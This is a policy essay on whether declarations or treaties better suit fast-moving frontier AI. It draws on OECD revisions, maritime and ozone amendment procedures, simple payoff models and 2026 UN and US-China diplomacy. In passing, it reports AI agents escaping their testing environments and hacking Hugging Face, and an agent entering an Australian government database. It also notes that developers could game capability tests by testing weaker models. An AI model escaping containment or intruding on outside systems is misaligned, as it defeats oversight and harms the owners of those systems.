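For comparing AI progress with negotiations, the growth rate matters more than the exact time horizon, and it seems more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But equal multiples don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

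The pace of AI progress may also change during a negotiation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic in which METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

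### Which provisions become outdated first

Computing thresholds age quickly. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumptively a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. In January 2025, less than six months after the Act entered into force, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

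6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold. EU legislators had expected something like this. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. It can also change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six.

Lists of tests may become outdated even faster. Researchers published GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. Their best result with GPT-4 was 39 percent. Ten months later, OpenAI announced that o1 had beaten experts with PhDs on the hardest part of the set. If a declaration had required companies to run GPQA, the scores would soon have been of little use to governments for comparing leading models.

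METR has had the same trouble with its own tests. It introduced its first set of time-horizon tasks in March 2025 and replaced it with a larger one in January 2026 (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that the new set could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, and in November it published results from another set with much longer tasks. METR is a small organisation that did not need any government's consent to make these changes, and it went through three sets in 20 months.

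Duties to report incidents, name a contact point or protect whistleblowers last much longer, because they don't depend on how a model works. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents applies to "any nuclear reactor", so its parties have not had to amend it for each new design. Incident reporting for AI could work the same way if "incident" is defined broadly. A list written in 2023 might have included harmful chatbot answers but missed AI agents breaking into outside systems, a risk that worried the leaders who signed the September 2026 statement.

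| Provision | What makes it outdated | Probable useful life |
|---|---|---|
| List of named tests | Models reach the top scores | 1 to 2 years |
| Computing threshold | Training becomes more efficient | 1 to 3 years |
| Definition of AI | New kinds of system appear | About 5 years |
| Duty to report incidents | New kinds of incident appear | Decades, if the wording is broad |

The last column is a rough judgment based on these few cases. General wording lasts longer partly because it commits governments to less, and companies can more easily argue that a broad duty doesn't apply to them. Negotiators who want precise rules therefore need a way to revise them.

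### How the OECD revised its principles

The OECD has changed its AI principles twice since ministers adopted them in May 2019. The original text defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and making predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition suited loan-scoring programs better than programs that write essays.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the OECD's Council approved a new definition of an AI system just over 11 months later, on 8 November 2023. The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs, allowed for implicit objectives, and recognised that some systems adapt after deployment.

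Ministers approved the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 3 May 2024, 17 months after ChatGPT's release and almost five years after the original. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, the revision gives more attention to safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information. The principles now also call for ways to override, repair or shut down systems that risk causing undue harm.

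The OECD gives generative AI as a reason for both revisions, so 11 and 17 months are reasonable upper limits on how long it took to respond. The bargaining itself probably took less time. The formal review before the second revision, a report to ministers from the OECD (2024), is dated 24 April, nine days before ministers approved the new text, so officials must have been preparing the changes while they wrote the review.

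Nobody had to ratify the new versions of the OECD principles, and the old ones did not stay in force for governments that were slow to respond. A treaty amendment, by contrast, often splits the parties into those that have accepted it and those that haven't. But governments may not change a declaration often, even when it is easy to do. The OECD did not change its principles for more than four years, while models went from writing short passages of text to passing professional exams.

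A quick revision can also cause trouble for people who have borrowed the old wording. *Defining AI Systems* points out that the OECD's new definition arrived while the EU's Parliament and member governments were stuck in talks on the AI Act, whose drafters had closely followed the previous one. The EU negotiators switched to something close to the new version, and the Council of Europe's negotiators, who were still working on their convention, could do the same. If the OECD revises its definition again, the parties to that convention will have to amend a treaty to match it.

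### Changing a treaty without ratifying it again

An ordinary treaty amendment repeats the slowest part of making a treaty, because parties must accept it individually and it takes effect only when enough have done so. Amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, for example, needed acceptance from two thirds of the parties. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but acceptances came in so slowly that in 1974 they wrote a new convention incorporating the changes.

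The 1974 convention uses tacit acceptance to amend most technical rules, so silence counts as consent. Parties adopt an amendment and set a deadline for objections, normally at least a year away. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if objectors control at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Otherwise, six months after the deadline, it takes effect for every party that has not objected.

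The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used this procedure to tighten security after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Date | Step | Months from mandate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | IMO members order a review of security rules | 0 |
| December 2002 | A conference adopts new rules for ships and ports | 13 |
| January 2004 | The period for objections ends | 25 |
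| July 2004 | The rules become binding | 31 |

By contrast, the IMO's 2004 convention on ballast water was a new treaty that governments had to ratify, and it took more than 13 years to enter into force. Ratification might have gone faster if the subject had been as urgent as terrorism, but tacit acceptance gave the security rules a start date that no government could delay by doing nothing.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a quicker procedure. Its parties can adjust the timetable for phasing out a chemical that the protocol already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. An adjustment binds every party six months after the UN formally notifies them, and none can opt out. To add a new chemical, however, they need an amendment, which binds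 only the states that ratify it.

The parties have several times adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting, which allows an unusually clean comparison.

| Meeting | Wait for the adjustments | Wait for the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 9 months | 26 months |
| Beijing, December 1999 | 8 months | 27 months |

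The same governments faced the same problem, so most of the extra 9 to 19 months probably comes from ratification. The adjustments were also substantial. In 1987 industrialised countries had agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In London they agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in Copenhagen they moved the deadline up to 1996.

An AI treaty could divide changes in a similar way. Parties might adjust a computing threshold or replace a list of tests by vote, and require ratification only for new duties. This would be slower than revising a declaration, and even the eight-month wait after London is long enough for the cost of achieving a given benchmark score to fall more than fivefold at Epoch's rate. But this approach would let a treaty keep precise rules without becoming useless after its first few years.

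Governments might be less willing to accept such a procedure for AI. Ozone negotiators mostly had to decide how fast to phase out chemicals, and companies were developing substitutes. Governments could reasonably raise an AI threshold to spare small developers or lower it to cover more efficient models. A government that could later be outvoted on this would have more reason to bargain hard over the original treaty, as Fearon's model predicts. The procedure also saves no time until the treaty is in force.

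### How long do the rules have to last?

A declaration starts working earlier, but a treaty may achieve more each month once it starts, so the better choice depends on how long the rules stay useful.

Take an invented example. A declaration takes effect 5 months after talks begin and achieves 20 percent of what its supporters want. A treaty takes effect after 48 months and achieves 80 percent. Suppose that the rules in both become useless T months after talks begin. The total effect, counted in months of complete success, is:

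Declaration: 0.2 × (T − 5)

Treaty: 0.8 × (T − 48), or nothing if T is less than 48

The two are equal when:

T = (0.8 × 48 − 0.2 × 5) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) ≈ 62 months

The declaration achieves more in total only if the rules become useless before month 62. By then the treaty has been in effect for only 14 months, but it achieves four times as much per month as the declaration.

Changing one assumption at a time gives a sense of what matters.

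| Assumption changed | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| None | 62 months |
| The treaty takes effect after 28 months | 36 months |
| The treaty takes effect after 60 months | 78 months |
| The declaration has no effect until month 23 | 56 months |
| The declaration achieves 10 percent | 54 months |
| The declaration achieves 40 percent | 91 months |
| The treaty achieves only 40 percent | 91 months |

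The Council of Europe's convention will need at least about 60 months to go from the start of negotiation to entry into force. The first company reports under the G7's Hiroshima code appeared in month 23. The convention's long delay makes little difference to the result, which depends much more on the convention's starting date and the relative strength of the two texts.

Relative strength is the hardest number to estimate. For the Seoul commitments, it could be 60 percent if we count every signatory with a published safety framework, or 30 percent if we count only those whose frameworks had conditions for halting both development and deployment. It could also be much lower, since some companies might have published frameworks even without the commitments.

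Rules also tend to lose their value gradually. Suppose they lose the same share of it every month from the start of talks. The declaration then does more if they lose half their value in less than:

(48 − 5) × ln 2 ÷ ln (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 21.5 months

This version slightly understates the case for treaties, since negotiators can update a draft until they adopt it. It still suggests that a list of named tests would do more good in a declaration, and a duty to report incidents would do more good in a treaty. A computing threshold could do more good in either, depending on whether the treaty's parties can adjust it.

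Both versions weight every month equally. If the greatest danger comes in the first three years, weak protection during those years could be worth more than strong protection afterwards.

States can also use both, with the declaration applying until the treaty replaces it.

| Useful life of the rules | Declaration only | Treaty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 62 months | 11.4 | 11.2 | 19.8 |
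| 120 months | 23.0 | 57.6 | 66.2 |

When the treaty arrives on time, having the declaration first adds 8.6 months of complete success. Each month by which the declaration delays the treaty removes 0.6 months, so a delay of more than about 14 months would make the combination worse than the treaty alone. The wait of three to five years that campaigners for blind readers feared would have far exceeded that limit. If the declaration instead brings the treaty forward by a year, the combination gains another 7.2 months. A year is a generous reading of what the voluntary chemicals procedure did for the Rotterdam Convention.

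## Does quick soft law suit frontier AI?

Quick voluntary texts suit shared terms, incident alerts and methods for testing models. They work poorly for limits on building or releasing AI, because a government that restricts its own companies wants assurance that rivals are doing the same. In late 2026 the main obstacle to such limits was that the United States rejected international controls, and faster drafting would not have changed that.

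Proposals for what governments should do next differ largely in what they assume about time, though their supporters don't always spell this out.

| Approach | Negotiating time | Pace of AI | Harm from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with voluntary steps | Months for each step | Slow enough for later steps to arrive in time | Small at first |
| Framework convention with protocols | Years, then less for each protocol | Too fast for fixed details, but general duties last | Tolerable if some strong duties apply early |
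| Treaty with a risk threshold | Short enough to finish before the worst dangers arrive | Fast, but computing still indicates risk | Possibly irreversible |
| Wait for a crisis | Long now, short under pressure | So fast that governments' interests change during talks | Governments can still recover |

### Start small and build

Governments that begin with voluntary steps can act where they already agree and leave harder questions for later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument before talks with China in November 2026, saying that as AI advances, so will "the need to engage in new areas of risk management" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij similarly urges states in UN talks to build on points of broad agreement.

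The voluntary procedure for trade in dangerous chemicals is good evidence for this approach, because it gave treaty negotiators a working system to adopt. But small steps don't always lead to larger ones, and the Forest Principles haven't in 34 years. A government that dislikes limits can keep agreeing to small steps as long as none of them leads to a limit.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wants to start with narrow agreements, but his plan is more demanding. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for ways to verify commitments, common standards for testing models, and a system for notifying others of serious incidents. The ban would add little to existing law, because the Biological Weapons Convention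 of 1972 already prohibits developing such weapons by any method. Verification would be a bigger change, because the convention has no inspectors.

### Agree a framework first

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think a framework convention may be the most workable kind of AI treaty. States could use the same institutions for every subject and wait to write each protocol until they understood the problem better.

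The wait for detailed rules can vary a great deal, as two older conventions show.

| Framework convention | First protocol with binding targets | Protocol in force | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer, March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3 years and 9 months |
| Climate change, May 1992 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 12 years and 9 months |

Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They therefore recommend a hybrid treaty that has a wide scope but sets specific duties from the start on subjects where states already agree. This would bring some rules into force sooner but give negotiators more to argue about in the first treaty.

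A framework also can't make states agree. The parties to the conventional weapons treaty added a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, but they still have not agreed to negotiate a binding one on autonomous weapons.

### Set the trigger in advance

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty covering developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Auditors would then examine the model, the developer's information security and its internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development, the treaty's strictest measure, only if the risks were unacceptable.

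A government that doubts the danger might be more willing to join, because it would give up relatively little if its doubts proved correct. The parties would also have agreed in advance on who can order a pause.

Choosing the threshold would be contentious. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ by up to a factor of 10,000. The table compares them with the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train the model underlying DeepSeek's R1.

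| Proposal | Threshold (operations) | Would it cover DeepSeek's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Yes |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Yes |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ | Yes |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ | Not on computing alone |

Leading models have already passed all four levels, so their developers would face audits as soon as the treaty applied. For them, only the pause would remain conditional.

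The threshold would also need regular revision. Miotti and Wasil suggest meeting at least once a year to review it, while the researchers Heim and Koessler say it may need revising every couple of months. Even the Montreal Protocol's fast adjustments took at least eight months to become binding.

The best objection to this treaty is that nobody has tests good enough to trigger a pause reliably. Scholefield and colleagues accept that evaluation is an immature science and can't yet certify a model as safe. They discuss Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer dangerous questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be harmless. Answering biology questions doesn't show that a model could help a novice make a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would convince a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help.

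Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on developers instead. That choice could matter more than the threshold, because auditors could seldom order a pause if they had to prove danger, while few developers could avoid one if they had to prove safety. A country with leading AI companies would have strong reason to fight over this during the negotiations.

### Wait for a crisis

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks that agreements are nearly impossible to reach before advanced AI arrives. The United States hosts most leading developers and can regulate them at home, so it needs little from other countries. Serious verification would expose secrets that the United States and China both want to protect. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is for. Talks that begin with deepfakes and jobs may turn to military power, and the more senior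 politicians who have taken over by then see little reason to honour the early compromises. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which almost failed when AI became a major political issue during the negotiations.

Leicht therefore expects narrow agreements after a shock, such as a serious cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. This is an argument against building institutions in advance, but Leicht still wants specialists to prepare by informing more governments about AI and writing short texts that leaders could adopt in part at a crisis meeting.

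One of Leicht's main examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which came after Britain could no longer afford the race to build warships and the United States had less need for them. The conference took less than three months. In the other, the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, negotiators needed almost 20 months to get from an interim agreement to the final one.

Waiting is reasonable only if the first crisis leaves governments able to respond. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), Liberia's UN ambassador, Lewis Brown, said in September 2026 that the Security Council could not wait for a total collapse before organising a collective defence. Leicht admits another danger, that leaders under pressure will write bad rules, as they did at Versailles in 1919.

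States have sometimes acted early, as when the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there. But neither superpower had much use for such weapons, whereas companies in several countries are competing to build more capable AI.

### Which tasks can a voluntary text handle?

Governments don't have to choose a single approach for everything. The four tasks below need very different amounts of trust.

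| Task | Does it depend on what others do? | Is a quick voluntary text enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Only on their using the same words | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Partly | Enough to start |
| Common testing methods | Partly | Yes for methods, not for trusting results |
| Limits on development or deployment | Heavily | Rarely, without verification |

Shared definitions are the easiest thing for governments to settle through soft law. Agreeing on them is the kind of coordination problem that Guzman and Meyer think suits soft law, since a government gains nothing by secretly using a different definition. The OECD's definition of an AI system spread even though no government was obliged to adopt it.

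However, some terms affect what governments have to do. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, has called for a common definition of an AI incident. If one government counts only attacks that cause damage and another counts every unauthorised entry, they will send each other very different reports. A voluntary text can still define the term, but governments are likely to argue over it more than over the definition of AI.

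Incident reporting can also begin quickly, because a government benefits from receiving a warning even if it has sent none itself. It is harder to ensure that governments hear about incidents at all. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The News International reported in a headline that Australia was informed only months later. A channel between governments would not have helped during those months unless the company had told a government. National law can require companies to report incidents, and California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state.

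Governments also have reasons to withhold warnings, which may reveal a weakness in their own systems or embarrass a leading company. They will therefore probably use a voluntary channel to report threats from criminals sooner than their own failures. The 1986 nuclear accident convention suggests that states would accept a binding duty to report, but perhaps only after an accident as frightening as Chernobyl.

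Governments benefit from each other's testing methods whether or not they trust each other. They can publish better tests and let anyone use them. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts can greatly alter a model's score, so two institutes could run the same benchmark and disagree about the result unless they also agreed on the prompts and tools.

If a high score on a dangerous skill could lead to a pause, the developer has a reason to test a weaker version of the model or make little effort to bring out its abilities. Before trusting the results, governments of other countries would want access to the model or the right to repeat the test, and a voluntary agreement on methods provides neither.

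### Why limits need assurance

Limits are hardest because a country that holds back alone can lose out. Suppose two countries each gain 10 if both limit their most advanced AI, and 4 if both race. If one races in secret while the other holds back, the first gains 12 and the second gets nothing. If the second finds out in time, it starts racing too and both get 4.

Let p be a country's confidence that the other will keep its promise, and d the chance of detecting a violation in time.

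Value of holding back: 10p + 4d(1 − p)

Value of racing: (12 − 8d)p + 4(1 − p)

| Chance of detecting a violation | Confidence needed before holding back makes sense |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | No level is enough |
| 40 percent | 67 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 75 percent | 20 percent |
| 90 percent | 7 percent |

The numbers are invented, but they show why good monitoring can partly replace trust. With no chance of detection, a country does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will comply. A treaty could make cheating less attractive by also putting the cheat's reputation at risk, but only if someone detects the cheating.

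Two older agreements show that verification can matter more than legal form. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. States later spent six years negotiating inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Iran nuclear deal was a set of political commitments rather than a treaty, yet it capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium, and IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. The inspectors relied partly on binding agreements that Iran already had with the agency, so the deal wasn't purely soft law. Its voluntary form made it easy for the United States to leave in 2018.

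A quick voluntary text could therefore contain limits on AI if governments had a reliable way to check them. They could try to check limits on training by monitoring computing power, because advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain and are fairly easy to count. But governments can't tell from chips alone what a model can do, and Leicht doubts that the great powers would open their training processes to outsiders. Designing acceptable inspections would probably take longer than writing the limit, whatever the text's legal form.

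### Five vetoes in the Security Council

France convened the Security Council on 23 September 2026 for its first meeting specifically on safety risks from advanced AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. Bengio, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue addressed the Council.

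The speakers at the UN Security Council broadly agreed that governments needed to act. Altman and Amodei wanted common testing standards and a system for reporting incidents. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share complete records of their agents' actions. Bengio went further and called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

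The Council's five permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution, wanted very different things.

| Country | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | Common rules and stronger oversight under the UN |
| United Kingdom | One set of global safety standards, with AI at the heart of its G20 presidency in 2027 |
| China | A role for the UN, open-source cooperation and no exclusive technology blocs |
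| Russia | Controls set by each country, and talks only between governments and by consensus |
| United States | No international controls |

The Russian position comes from Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting. The American position was the clearest. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that concerns about controlling AI were no reason to pause it or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Donald Trump had called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" that week (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

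China sounded more open. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. But China risks little by supporting oversight while the United States is certain to block it. We will learn how far China would go only if someone proposes inspecting Chinese developers.

### A forum for everyone

The UN's separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all UN members. It began in September 2025 and, after months of consultations, held a two-day session in Geneva in July 2026. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. De Mooij reports that protecting children from AI-related harm stood out among the summary's recurring themes.

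The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the new co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities. By then the Dialogue will have existed for about 20 months and held four days of formal sessions. If METR's recent trend continues, the tasks the best models can finish will become roughly seven times longer between the two sessions.

More meeting days would help a little. The deeper problem De Mooij identifies is that including everyone, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy, also makes it hard to agree on more than the least willing countries will accept. The Dialogue is therefore better placed to spread shared terms and bring in countries that the AI summits left out than to agree on limits for frontier developers. Interest in AI is growing. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022.

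### Washington and Beijing talk to each other

Two days after the Council meeting, the White House announced an agreement with China on AI. Xi Jinping was on a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and economic officials meeting in New York had already discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

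Each government published its own wording, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text called it an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term. If so, China didn't use it in its own announcement. Treaty negotiators would have had to resolve this difference, but here it did no obvious harm because both texts plainly referred to the same dialogue.

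The agreement took little drafting, but it left most practical questions open. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Until they settle those points, we can't count the channel as a quick success.

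Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Xi and Joe Biden had made a similar statement in 2024, but only about the use of nuclear weapons.

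Bessent gave two versions of Trump and Xi's promise on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first version could stop a drone from choosing its own target, while the second would not restrict most autonomous weapons. Neither country can easily check whether a person approved the other's strikes, so the promise will hold mainly where both would have kept humans in charge anyway.

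The two governments are also still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent argued that American developers had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a government that holds this view will not give up that lead for an unverified promise.

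So far, the American record fits Leicht's account fairly well. The United States refused a global system but accepted a narrow deal with its main rival after AI agents had caused real incidents. The record would also fit the case for starting small if the dialogue produces common tests. The first indication of whether it will should come in mid-December, when Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

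### Is disagreement slower than drafting?

Disagreement between the major powers is now a much bigger obstacle to limits on frontier AI than drafting time. The United States refuses to begin talks, so there are no negotiations to speed up. Talks on the nuclear test ban were similarly deadlocked for years over inspections, and the final round took only ten days.

This is less true of the easier tasks. The members of the international testing network already wanted to cooperate, yet they took about two years to complete their first guidance. The US-China channel now needs staff, a definition of an incident and rules for handling secrets. In both cases, the delay comes from technical and administrative work, which more people could probably speed up.

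Drafting time will also matter again if the major powers become willing to accept limits, because they may not stay willing for long. Suppose their willingness lasts 12 months on average and has the same chance of ending in the next month however long it has already lasted. The chance that they are still willing when negotiators finish after t months is e^(−t/12).

| Time needed to finish a text | Opportunity lasts 12 months on average | Opportunity lasts 24 months on average |
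|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 66 percent | 81 percent |
| 12 months | 37 percent | 61 percent |
| 28 months | 10 percent | 31 percent |

The first and last rows match the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's negotiation. Legal form explains little of why a declaration looks much safer on these figures. Treaty negotiators could also move up the table if they already had a draft text and a tested method of verification. Preparing both would be worthwhile even while the United States refuses to negotiate, because inspection methods take years to develop and a crisis may leave only months to use them.
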